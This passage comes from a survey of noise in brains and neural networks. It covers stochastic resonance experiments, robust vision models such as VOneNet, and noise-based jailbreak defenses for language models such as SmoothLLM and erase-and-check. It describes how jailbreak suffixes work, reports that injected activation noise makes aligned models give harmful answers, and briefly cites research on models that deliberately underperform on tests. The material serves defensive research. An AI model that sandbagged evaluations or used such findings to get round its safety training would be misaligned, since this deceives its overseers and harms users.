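| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The difference peaks at 0.16 when σ is about 0.74. With much less noise, the input rarely reaches the threshold, and with much more noise, the neuron fires almost as often without the signal as with it.

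In the last column, the threshold is 0.25, halfway between the two inputs. The neuron then does better at every noise level, and best with no noise. So the noise only partly makes up for a badly placed threshold.

Groups of neurons can be an exception. Suppose 100 neurons all have a threshold of 0.5 and receive the same input. Without noise, all 100 fire whether the input is 0.6 or 0.9, so their output can't distinguish the two. If each neuron has independent noise with σ = 0.5, about 58 fire for an input of 0.6 and about 79 for 0.9, give or take four or five. Moving the shared threshold would not produce this graded response, because a single threshold can only divide inputs into two groups. The noise must be independent, since neurons with identical noise would still all fire together.

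Researchers call this suprathreshold stochastic resonance because it occurs even for signals above the threshold. Voronenko, Stannat and Lindner (2015), in *Shifting Spike Times or Adding and Deleting Spikes*, found it in two mathematical models of neural populations. In the model where noise adds and deletes spikes, the effect appeared regardless of population size.

Even in a group of neurons, a noise-free design can do better if the thresholds differ. With thresholds of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, exactly 60 neurons would fire for an input of 0.6 and 90 for 0.9. McDonnell and Abbott accept that noise has no benefit in a fully optimized population, but they consider the optimal arrangement too complex for real neurons to achieve, while a simpler noisy population can come close to it under a wide range of conditions.

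Neither argument carries over easily to ordinary artificial networks. Training adjusts their thresholds, and most of their units output graded numbers instead of all-or-nothing spikes.

### Experiments that add noise

In 1993, Douglass and colleagues ran the first experiment on whether noise helps living neurons respond to weak signals. They applied weak pulses to movement-sensitive cells in the tail of a crayfish, and the signal stood out more clearly in the cells' spikes when they added noise to the pulses (Suzuki and Asakawa, 2022, *Stochastic Resonance in Organic Electronic Devices*). They did not test whether the crayfish benefited.

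In *Use of Behavioural Stochastic Resonance by Paddle Fish for Feeding*, Russell, Wilkens and Moss (1999) studied feeding in paddlefish, which locate plankton by sensing its faint electric fields. When the researchers applied a moderately noisy electric field to the water, the fish detected plankton over a significantly wider area. Swarms of plankton also produce electrical noise, so the fish may benefit from it in the wild.

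*Stochastic resonance improves vision in the severely impaired* (Itzcovich, Riani and Sannita, 2017) tested 14 people with severe visual impairments. The researchers showed each person letters slightly brighter than a gray background, usually with just too little contrast for that person to read. They then added flickering noise to every pixel at six strengths, with standard deviations from 6 to 90 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, showing 20 letters at each strength.

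Participants recognized between 0% and 30% of the letters without noise, and between 20% and 80% at their individual best noise levels. Those levels ranged from 6 to 30, and everyone's recognition got worse when the noise exceeded their best level. The improvement was statistically significant for 10 of the 14 people, and three who returned two weeks later showed similar patterns.

Picking the best of six results exaggerates the gain somewhat. A person who recognized 15% of letters on average, whatever the noise, would score about 25% in the best of six rounds by luck. But the average improvement was almost 40 percentage points, too large for luck to explain. The practical value of adding noise is less clear, because a device that can add noise to a picture can usually also increase the contrast, and the experiment did not compare the two.

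Noise can also steady people's balance. White, Babič and colleagues (2019) report in *The Promise of Stochastic Resonance in Falls Prevention* that healthy people's balance improved by 5–26% when electrodes behind their ears delivered noisy currents too weak to feel. Vibration under the feet helped older adults and people with diabetes when it was too weak to feel, but vibration they could feel made balance worse.

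In one experiment, vibration made walking more regular in older adults whose steps had varied a lot, but less regular in those whose steps had varied little. White and colleagues caution that trials had been small and lasted no more than 24 hours.

### Do brains use their own noise?

All of these experiments added noise from outside the body. McDonnell and Abbott point out that such results show only that neurons respond to signals in a nonlinear way, which makes stochastic resonance possible. To show that a brain uses its own noise, an experimenter would have to remove that noise, change nothing else and find that the animal performs worse. Suzuki and Asakawa think the question can't be answered until someone can control the noise inside an animal while it processes information.

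The gains from added noise may even count against the idea. If an animal's own noise were already at the best level for a task, adding more should make performance worse. The improvements suggest that the natural level was too low for the very weak signals in these experiments, though it could still be right for the stronger signals animals usually deal with.

The biologist Jakob Tougaard objected more generally that stochastic resonance is a poor strategy for detecting signals. An ideal detector always does worse with more noise, and noise improves only a flawed detector, such as one with the badly placed threshold in the example. Ward and colleagues replied with counterexamples and argued that the performance of the whole animal matters more than that of single neurons. Tougaard conceded that noise improved the output of their models, but maintained that it only compensated for the way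 neurons produce spikes.

McDonnell and Abbott agree with Ward. They say it would be more surprising if the brain did not exploit noise than if it did, because evolution has to work with imperfect parts and cannot eliminate the noise. Their argument makes it plausible that noise is useful, but it isn't evidence that any particular brain function depends on noise.

Hearing may offer a better test. Fibers of the healthy auditory nerve fire partly at random, and deafened ears lack this random activity. Several researchers have therefore proposed adding controlled noise to the signals of cochlear implants, which stimulate the nerve electrically. If the added noise improved hearing, that would suggest the natural noise had been useful.

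### Variation for learning

Experiments on birdsong come much closer to removing a brain's own noise. Young male zebra finches learn to sing by imitating an adult, and their early attempts vary widely. In *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit* (2005), Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee used drugs to silence LMAN, a brain area that sends signals to the song-production circuit. The young birds' songs quickly became much less variable, and the variation returned when the drug wore off. Neurons in LMAN also fired very differently from one performance to the next. A specific brain circuit therefore generates much of the variation, so imprecise muscle control can't account for all of it.

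*Performance Variability Enables Adaptive Plasticity of "Crystallized" Adult Birdsong* (Tumer and Brainard, 2007) showed how such variation can help learning. Adult Bengalese finches sing very consistently, but the pitch of each syllable still varies slightly. The experimenters played a burst of noise whenever the pitch of a chosen syllable fell on one side of a cutoff, and the birds shifted their pitch to avoid it. A bird that always sang the syllable at exactly the same pitch could not have discovered that another pitch would avoid the noise.

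However, silencing LMAN removes useful guidance along with the noise, so it does not isolate the effect of the variation. Andalman and Fee found in 2009 that LMAN also pushes the pitch in the direction that avoids errors.

This kind of noise lets the bird try out alternatives, and most of it disappears once the bird has learned the song. The noise in most defenses serves a different purpose. The closest engineering parallel is probably reinforcement learning, in which a program tries random actions and repeats the ones that earn rewards.

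### Unpredictability toward opponents

Animals may also benefit from being hard to predict, for the same reason that a player of matching pennies should choose heads or tails at random. An animal that always fled in the same direction would be easy to catch for a predator that had learned the pattern. But fleeing in a completely random direction would sometimes take the animal toward the predator.

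Cockroaches avoid both problems. *Cockroaches Keep Predators Guessing by Using Preferred Escape Trajectories* (Domenici, Booth and colleagues, 2008) found that each cockroach runs along one of several preferred paths, each at a fixed angle from the threat. The predator can't tell which path the cockroach will take, although the set of paths stays the same.

*Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which rats chose between two options while a computer tried to predict their choices. The rats earned a reward when the computer guessed wrong. They exploited patterns in the predictions of weaker versions of the program, but when a version was too strong to outwit this way, they stopped basing their choices on the results of earlier ones.

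The experimenters could influence the rats' switch to unpredictable behavior by altering signals to the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain area that normally helps animals use past experience. This is good evidence that rats can turn unpredictable behavior on and off, and that they use it mainly when planning fails. It does not show that molecular noise produces the choices, because a deterministic process can be just as unpredictable to an opponent who can't observe its internal state. A pseudo-random generator with a secret seed is one example.

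### Noise as a measure of uncertainty

Another theory holds that neural variation represents uncertainty. When several interpretations fit a picture, the brain might switch rapidly between them, spending more time on the more likely ones, rather than calculate a probability for each. Each pattern of activity would then be a random sample from the possible interpretations, and greater variation would mean greater uncertainty.

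Berkes, Orbán and colleagues (2011) tested one prediction of this theory in *Spontaneous Cortical Activity Reveals Hallmarks of an Optimal Internal Model of the Environment*. When an animal has nothing to see, the samples should reflect what it generally expects to see. If those expectations match the world, activity in the dark should resemble the average activity that natural scenes produce. In recordings from the visual cortex of ferrets, the two kinds of activity became more similar as the animals grew up, and the match was specific to natural scenes.

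In *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex* (2016), Orbán and colleagues showed that the theory also accounts for how variation in the visual cortex depends on the image being viewed. This evidence is indirect, since other mechanisms could produce similar patterns. Under a rival theory, probabilistic population codes, the brain can read uncertainty from a population's response at a single moment, without waiting for a series of samples.

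### An artificial visual cortex

The best-known attempt to copy neural noise is VOneNet, which Dapello, Marques and colleagues introduced in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs* (2020). They had noticed that adversarial training makes a network's activity more like that of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process images. So they tested whether placing a simulated V1 at the front of an ordinary network would make the network more robust.

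The simulated V1 processes a picture in three steps.

1. A bank of fixed filters measures how strongly each part of the picture resembles stripes of a particular width and orientation. The settings of the filters follow measurements of real neurons.
2. Simple nonlinear functions, modeled on two types of cell in V1, convert the results into responses.
3. The network adds random noise to each response. Stronger responses get more noise, since the variance of a real neuron's spike count is roughly equal to its mean.

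The rest of VOneNet learns in the usual way, without adversarial training. It resisted weak attacks much better than an ordinary network, and the noise was an important reason. According to the survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), using noise only during training improved robustness more than using it only at run time.

The filters also contribute to robustness. In *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023), choosing the filter settings evenly from the same range, instead of matching them to measured neurons, reduced robustness to damaged pictures by a relative 8.7%. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) removes the noise from VOneNet's front end and keeps the deterministic parts.

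### Why the noise helped

*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021) examines what the noise does inside VOneNet. Running the network repeatedly on one picture gives a cloud of slightly different activations. An attacker's change to the picture shifts the cloud. If the shift is small compared with the cloud's width, the two clouds largely overlap, and the later layers receive much the same activations as before.

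To measure the overlap, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish the activations for clean pictures from those for attacked ones. The classifier failed more often with weaker attacks and stronger noise. But stronger noise also makes the clouds of different classes overlap, which reduces accuracy on clean pictures. Robust accuracy was therefore highest at a moderate noise level.

Randomized smoothing relies on the same fact, that a small shift barely changes which noisy versions are likely. But VOneNet uses a single draw instead of a vote and has no certificate. Adversarial training instead keeps the attacker's change small as it passes through the layers.

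The form of the noise mattered little in these tests. A VOneNet that added the same amount of Gaussian noise to every response was only slightly less robust than the original. Dapello and colleagues attacked both with 64 steps of PGD, averaging eight gradients at each step.

They also built a network that recognizes which of 793 words a person says in a short recording, and added Gaussian noise to a simulation of the inner ear's output. With noise in both training and use, this network was almost as robust as an adversarially trained one. When they switched the noise off after training, it became less robust, but still significantly more so than a network trained without noise. Part of the gain therefore came from the weights rather than from noise confusing the attacker's gradients.

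### Stronger attacks on VOneNet

The image tests used very small changes. Dapello and colleagues compared the networks' internal activity under attacks with budgets of 1/1020 and 1/255, which are a quarter of a brightness step and one full step. Every network's accuracy fell to zero as the attacks became stronger.

Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, retested the idea on CIFAR-10 with the usual attack budget of 8/255, about 16 times the budget used in VOneNet's most favorable comparisons. They placed the simulated V1 in front of a small network and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD, averaging ten gradients at each step. They also replaced the V1 filters with random filters or with wavelets, which split an image into details of different sizes.

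| First stage | Noise | Clean accuracy | PGD with averaging | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated V1 | Neuron-like | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| Simulated V1 | None | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Random filters | Neuron-like | 68.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% |
| Wavelets | Bell curve, σ = 0.2 | 46.1% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| Wavelets | None | 76.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary layer, adversarial training | None | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

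VOneNet's robust accuracy of 9.5% is slightly below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, but well above the result without noise. The noise therefore helped, though only in combination with suitable filters. Su and Kempe removed the noise from both training and use, so their results don't contradict the finding that training with noise has a lasting benefit. However, nobody has shown that this benefit holds against attacks this strong.

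The noisy networks did better under AutoAttack than under PGD, as DiffPure did. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) points out that AutoAttack's version for random systems contains only gradient-based attacks, which can fail when a network's gradients are masked. The PGD results are therefore the better guide to how robust the noisy networks are.

The wavelet network's worst result, 24.8%, is close to the adversarially trained network's 26.2%. But it is 12 points less accurate on clean pictures, and adding the noise lowered its accuracy by 30 points. It also isn't based on measurements of monkeys, which suggests that imitating V1 closely is not essential.

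Su and Kempe found that plain bell-curve noise after the V1 filters gave almost no robustness, and concluded that the noise had to be neuron-like. But the difference may come from the strength of the noise rather than its form. By their formula, the neuron-like noise has a standard deviation of at least 0.76 even when a filter does not respond, while the strongest plain noise they tried there had a standard deviation of 0.35. Dapello and colleagues matched the strengths more closely and found little difference between the two kinds of noise.

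### Correlated noise

Noise in the brain is often correlated, meaning that neurons tend to vary together. Preble and colleagues tested whether copying this feature helps a small network that classifies grayscale pictures of clothing. They measured how a particular modification, such as motion blur, changed the activations in one layer. They then added noise that was strongest in the directions of those changes and retrained the later layers on clean pictures. This taught the network to ignore the kind of variation the modification causes.

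The table shows accuracy on modified pictures when the noise came from the same kind of modification. The two kinds of noise have the same average strength. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 16% of the brightness range.

| Modification | Correlated noise | Uncorrelated noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attack | 35% | 9% | 0% |
| Square attack | 75% | 59% | 6% |
| Motion blur | 64% | 29% | 30% |
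| Rotation | 63% | 30% | 28% |
| Brightness | 84% | 44% | 57% |
| Contrast | 49% | 16% | 23% |

Correlated noise helped in every case, while uncorrelated noise did not help with motion blur and lowered accuracy after changes in brightness and contrast. But the gains mostly disappeared when the noise was based on a different everyday modification from the one being tested. For example, noise based on rotation did not protect against blur. As with randomized robot simulators, the designer has to know in advance which changes the system will face.

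Noise based on one attack also protected against others. But Preble and colleagues don't describe averaging the attacks' gradients over the noise, so the network's robustness to PGD may be lower than the table shows. Adversarial training was better anyway, with 74% accuracy under a weaker PGD attack compared with 57% for correlated noise.

The paper presents the method as a proof of concept. The method needs matching pairs of clean and modified pictures, which an animal would not normally have, so it is unclear whether a brain could shape its noise similarly.

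### Other brain-inspired networks

*Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) adds noise to artificial neurons that fire all-or-nothing spikes. Suppose such a neuron has a threshold of 1, and an attacker raises its voltage from 0.99 to 1.01. Without noise, this change makes the neuron spike. With noise of σ = 0.1, it only raises the probability of a spike from 46% to 54%. The method also trains the network to keep voltages away from the threshold, so we can't credit its overall robustness to the noise alone.

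*Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) models the electrical connections between cells in the eye. Three versions of the model, trained with random black and white pixels, kept between 69% and 85% accuracy under attack. The same noise did not help two other defenses, which compress the picture or reduce its number of brightness levels. But two of the three versions did better against PGD than against the weaker, single-step attack that PGD improves on (83.1% versus 75.7% for one of them). This usually means PGD failed to find changes that would have fooled the model, so the true robustness is probably lower.

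A network of artificial oscillators has the highest recent score. The oscillators rotate and pull their neighbors into step, loosely like rhythmic activity in the brain, and they start in random positions for each prediction. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, averaging over 20 draws. This is higher than the 71.3% it lists for DiffPure, but it was measured with the version of AutoAttack for random systems and may be too high for the same reasons.

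Habibi and colleagues attribute the network's robustness to the oscillators' interactions and to preliminary training in which the network learns to predict one altered view of a picture from another. The oscillator network scored 65.0% without that training, and an ordinary network had almost no robustness even with it. When each oscillator could rotate in four dimensions instead of two, accuracy on clean pictures rose but robust accuracy fell sharply.

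## Does added noise protect language models?

Most of the defenses so far add small random numbers to pictures. A language model instead receives a prompt, the text a user submits, and splits it into tokens. Tokens are words or pieces of words, each with a number from a fixed list. Adding 0.3 to a token's number does not give another token, and tokens 500 and 501 may be unrelated. Gaussian noise and the certificate based on it therefore cannot be applied directly to a prompt.

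A defense can instead change characters or tokens in the prompt at random, but this will sometimes change the question, and the correct answer may change with it. A slightly speckled photograph of a cat still shows a cat, whereas changing one letter turns "the bridge is now safe" into "the bridge is not safe".

The noise can also go into the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) adds random noise to the embeddings and combines the results as the model generates each token of its answer. But replacing one token with another can change the embedding a lot, so a guarantee for small changes to the embeddings might not cover even a single changed word.

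Researchers have mainly used noise to defend against jailbreaks, prompts that make a model give harmful answers it was trained to refuse.

### Voting over altered prompts

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) adapted randomized smoothing to this problem in *SmoothLLM*. They had noticed that many automated attacks add a string of text to a harmful request, and that the string often stops working when a few of its characters change. Their defense has five steps.

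1. Make N copies of the prompt, usually no more than 20.
2. In each copy, replace a random q percent of the characters with random ones. Other versions insert extra characters or replace one continuous stretch.
3. Run the language model once on each copy.
4. Use a separate program, the judge, to label each answer harmful or harmless. The answers are worded differently, so without these labels there would be nothing to count.
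5. Take the majority label, and return a randomly chosen answer that has it.

If each copy independently produces a harmful answer with probability p, the vote fails with probability

Σ C(N, t)·pᵗ·(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every t greater than N/2,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. This formula gives the following failure rates:

| Harmful answers from a single copy | Vote over 2 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies |
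|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 40% | 16% | 17% | 13% |
| 60% | 36% | 63% | 76% |
| 80% | 64% | 97% | 99.7% |

Voting helps a lot if the random changes usually stop the attack, but if they usually don't, adding copies makes the attack more likely to succeed. Two copies work surprisingly well because a tie counts as harmless, so the vote fails only if both answers are harmful. In Robey and colleagues' tests with 10% of characters replaced, two copies cut the attack's success rate from 98.0% to 13.9% for Vicuna and from 52.0% to 3.1% for Llama 2. With more than six copies, the rate fell below 1% for both models.

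Some of this protection might be available without noise. If the majority of answers are harmful, SmoothLLM returns one of them, even though the judge has labeled it harmful. A designer who trusts the judge could run the model once on the original prompt and block the answer if the judge labels it harmful.

### A guarantee that depends on the attack

The Gaussian certificate for images holds for any change within the radius. SmoothLLM's guarantee instead assumes that the attacker's added text is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack always fails once k or more of the text's characters have changed. The probability that a random copy changes at least k of them then determines how often the vote fails. But a defender can't tell whether a new prompt meets this assumption.

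Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that the success rate of attacks fell steadily as noise changed more characters in the prompt, but did not drop to zero at any particular number of changes. For one attack on Llama 2, the success rate after k changes was about 0.292·e^(−0.376k) + 0.013. They therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more changes.

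In the paper's example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them added by the attacker, and each copy has 24 characters replaced at random. An organization accepts ε = 0.05, and the fitted curve falls below 5% at k = 6.

1. On average, 10 of the 24 replacements fall in the added text. The probability that at least 6 do is 97.8%.
2. Each copy therefore gives a harmless answer with probability at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 92.9%.
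3. A single copy fails at most 7.1% of the time, a vote over two copies 0.5%, and a vote over ten copies 0.002%.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest ten copies to reach a success rate of 95% for the defense, but by their formula two would be enough.

The very low failure rates require the 5% limit to hold for each individual attack, but the fitted curve is an average over many attacks. Suppose 5% of attacks work no matter which characters are changed, and the rest always fail. The average is still 5%, but the system fails against those 5% of attacks however many copies vote. The curve levels off at 1.3%, which suggests that some attacks may work regardless of which characters are changed. The experiments also covered only two models, each with seven billion parameters, and attackers who did not adapt to the defense.

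### Guarantees that count edits

Other methods avoid assumptions about how fragile an attack is. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) classifies prompts as safe or harmful by voting over copies that each keep only a random sample of the tokens. The guarantee covers a limited number of edits because, when few tokens are edited, many copies contain none of them.

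For example, suppose an attacker replaces 3 tokens in a prompt of 100. If each copy keeps 10 tokens, about 73% of the copies contain none of the replacements. The attacker can then shift the vote by at most 27 percentage points, so the label can't change if it had more than 77% of the votes before the attack. If each copy keeps 50 tokens, only 12% of the copies avoid the replacements, which is too few to guarantee even a unanimous label. Keeping fewer tokens therefore strengthens the guarantee but lowers accuracy, because it is hard to judge a request from a tenth of its words.

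*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a more general calculation for random defenses. It treats finding the worst possible model as a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The items are the possible noisy prompts. As in the proof for Gaussian noise, the worst model gives safe answers to the noisy prompts that the noise produces often from the original prompt but rarely from the attacked one. If the model's output for each noisy prompt must be 0 or 1, a more exact version of the calculation gives a slightly better guarantee.

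### Checking a prompt with parts erased

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) get a guarantee without adding noise. Their method, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter that labels prompts safe or harmful. The filter checks the submitted prompt, then versions with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to d tokens. If it flags any version as harmful, the system rejects the prompt.

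If an attacker adds up to d tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the erased versions is exactly the original request. If the filter recognizes that request as harmful, the system also rejects the attacked prompt, whatever the attacker added. The certified accuracy is therefore the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests. This was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 test prompts with a much smaller classifier trained for the task. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who rewords the request itself.

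The method gives the filter many chances to reject a harmless prompt by mistake. With d = 20, the filter checks 21 versions of each prompt. If each version had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the system would reject 10% of harmless prompts. In practice the errors overlap, and the system using Llama 2 accepted 97% of harmless prompts.

The number of checks depends heavily on where the attacker can add tokens. The figures below are for a submitted prompt of 50 tokens.

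| Possible position of the added tokens | Most tokens added | Versions to check |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 811 |
| Scattered anywhere | 3 | 20,876 |

With the small classifier, checking a prompt for up to two scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds, and checking for up to six took 28 seconds.

Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random 30% of the versions when the attacker could add up to 20 tokens at the end. This detected more than 90% of attacked prompts but lost the guarantee. Erasing part of the added text must often be enough to reveal an attack, because a random 30% sample would include the version with all 20 added tokens erased only about 30% of the time. A deterministic shortcut, which repeatedly erased the token whose removal made the prompt look most harmful, did at least as well, detecting more than 94% after nine rounds. The attacks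 in both tests targeted the filter alone, so these detection rates may be too high.

### The cost in calls and quality

SmoothLLM runs the full language model N times for every prompt, including harmless ones. Erase-and-check runs only the filter repeatedly, which takes much less compute if the filter is small.

Altered characters also make ordinary questions harder to understand. Robey and colleagues tested this on PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks. With 5% of characters altered and 20 copies, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. Since guessing would score 50%, Llama 2 lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

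They also describe a variant that answers the unaltered prompt if at least one copy gets a harmless answer. They report that the variant avoids the loss of quality on an instruction-following test and is about as robust. But under the rule they describe, refusing a single copy of an attack prompt would make the system answer the original, so it is unclear how the variant stays robust.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) instead makes the copies by rewriting the prompt in ways meant to preserve its meaning, such as paraphrasing. This should do less damage to ordinary questions, but a faithful paraphrase of a harmful request is still harmful, so the protection depends on the model recognizing the harm more easily in the new wording.

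Two evaluations of such defenses gave mixed results. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) reports that its own method withstood adaptive attacks. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) found that smoothing and erasing changed the average rate of harmful answers by less than three percentage points, even with prompts not tailored to the defenses.

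### Certificates for network traffic

Gaussian smoothing works for a language model when the attacker controls numbers instead of words. Li's intrusion detector adds noise only to the traffic measurements an attacker can set, then uses a fixed template to turn the noisy measurements into text for the model to classify. The usual certificate applies because the theorem allows any base classifier, including one that first converts its input to text.

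Li tested two models with eight billion parameters each, using 220 model calls per certified input. With σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.05, certified accuracy on two datasets was 14–57% without noise training and 68–100% with it. On a third dataset, doubling the number of noisy training copies raised certified accuracy from at most 10% to 76% for one model and 69% for the other.

Training a model with the same noise it would face in use mattered more than choosing which measurements to add noise to. One model, trained with noise only on the measurements an attacker controls, had a certified accuracy of 76% on one dataset when noise was added to those measurements and 4% when it was added to all of them. When Li trained models with noise on every measurement, the gap shrank to between 4 and 19 points.

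Some measurements take only discrete values, which limits the guarantee. Network packets, for instance, carry flags that are either 0 or 1, and flipping one moves the input by a distance of 1. With σ = 0.25 and 200 votes, the largest possible radius is 0.46, so no certificate covers an attacker who flips a flag. With σ = 1.0 the limit rises to 1.83, but for one of the models on the dataset with the most flags, the median certified radius was 0.96, still short of the distance of one flip.

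### Noise inside the model

Noise in a language model's activations can weaken the safety training it is meant to support. Engineers often save computation by rounding activations or setting small ones to zero, which causes errors throughout the model. In *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured these errors, then added similarly distributed random noise to ten safety-trained models and gave each model 520 harmful requests.

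The table shows half of the models, each at the strength of Gaussian noise that produced the most harmful answers. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | Noise σ | Harmful answers without noise | With noise | Perplexity without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.045 | 1.3% | 56.7% | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.075 | 0.2% | 69.2% | 8.1 | 14.8 |
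| Phi-3-Mini | 0.040 | 0.0% | 82.6% | 6.7 | 24.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.200 | 34.6% | 73.2% | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.200 | 0.0% | 37.5% | 5.7 | 5.8 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models lose safety before usefulness. Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-32B clearly support this, since their perplexity hardly changed. Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity nearly doubled, although Zhang and colleagues report that it lost almost no usefulness. Setting the smallest quarter of that model's activations to zero gives better evidence, because the rate of harmful answers rose from 0.2% to 28.9% while perplexity stayed at 8.1. With much stronger noise, models produced gibberish, and the rate of harmful answers fell again.

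Noise in the first few layers caused most of the damage. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, harmful requests normally produce activations that are similar to one another and different from those for harmless requests. Noise made the two groups overlap, which may be why the model stopped detecting requests it should refuse.

This problem could affect defenses that add noise inside a model, including those that add it to embeddings, because that noise passes through the sensitive early layers. Voting may not help, because noise could make most answers to a request harmful. Engineers need to test refusals at the noise level they plan to use, since good performance on ordinary text does not show that safety training still works.

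Zhang and colleagues propose adding similar noise during safety training so that the model learns to refuse harmful requests despite it, much as engineers train a classifier on noisy inputs before smoothing it. They report that this kept models safe under several kinds of approximation.

Later, less direct evidence points the same way. Kumarappan and Mehrotra cite a 2026 study, co-written by Kumarappan, which found that rounding the numbers a model stores while reading a prompt can silently destroy its safety training. Rounding is not random noise, so the study does not replicate the injected-noise experiment.

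Noise in the weights can also remove unwanted behavior. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* studies models that deliberately underperform on tests. Noise normally lowers a model's score, but it raised these models' scores, probably because it disrupted the underperformance before doing much damage to their abilities. Refusal and deliberate underperformance may both be more fragile than a model's general abilities. If so, noise would tend to remove them first, whether or not the designer wants to keep them.

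## Why do identical inputs give different outputs, and what does repeatability cost?

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even when no defense adds noise. Much of this variation is deliberate. At each step the model computes a score for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random, favoring high scores. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that most modern software does this by adding a random number to each score and taking the token with the highest total. A setting called temperature multiplies the random numbers. Sampling is therefore a form of injected noise. Using the same seed produces the same random numbers.

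Identical prompts often give different answers even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the token with the highest score instead of sampling at random. *Same Prompt, Different Answer* describes 4,104 experiments, all at temperature zero with fixed seeds. Models on local machines reproduced their own outputs 95.6% of the time, while models behind online services did so only 22.1% of the time.

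This remaining variation is incidental. *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* (Messina and Scotta, 2026) expresses it as the temperature at which an ideal system would vary by the same amount.

Sometimes the input has changed without anyone noticing. The template for Llama 3.2 prompts normally inserts the current date, so the same question becomes a different text after midnight. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that in tests run over two days, the date change alone made up to 37.6% of prompts appear to give different results on different processors. Online services may also update a model without telling their users. But answers vary even when the text and the model stay the same, mostly because of rounding.

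### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store a limited number of digits and round after every operation. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, the whole numbers just above 256 go up in steps of two, so 257 rounds to 256. As a result,

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

A language model adds up long lists of numbers, and a graphics processor divides each list among units that work at the same time. How it divides a list depends on how much other work it has. That amount changes from moment to moment because servers process several users' requests together in batches of varying size.

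*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a row of four numbers, say 256, 1, 1 and 1. If the request is alone, the software splits the row between two units to keep both busy, giving (256 + 1) + (1 + 1) = 258. If the batch contains four requests, each unit takes whole rows and adds from left to right, giving ((256 + 1) + 1) + 1 = 256. Either calculation gives the same result every time, but a user can't control how many other requests are in the batch. Real software usually keeps extra digits while adding, so the differences are much smaller than here.

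In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified changing batch sizes as the largest source of this variation (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). In the lab's best-known example, which Karvonen and colleagues cite, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs at temperature zero.

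### How one token changes an answer

A tiny rounding difference matters only when two tokens are almost tied for first place. Such ties are rare, but a long answer has many opportunities for one. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing, a 512-token answer would have a 40% chance of containing at least one change, and a 10,000-token answer would almost certainly contain one.

Each token depends on the ones before it, so one changed token can redirect the rest of the answer. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two answers to a request usually matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched completely. After the first difference, most pairs had almost no further stretch of matching text.

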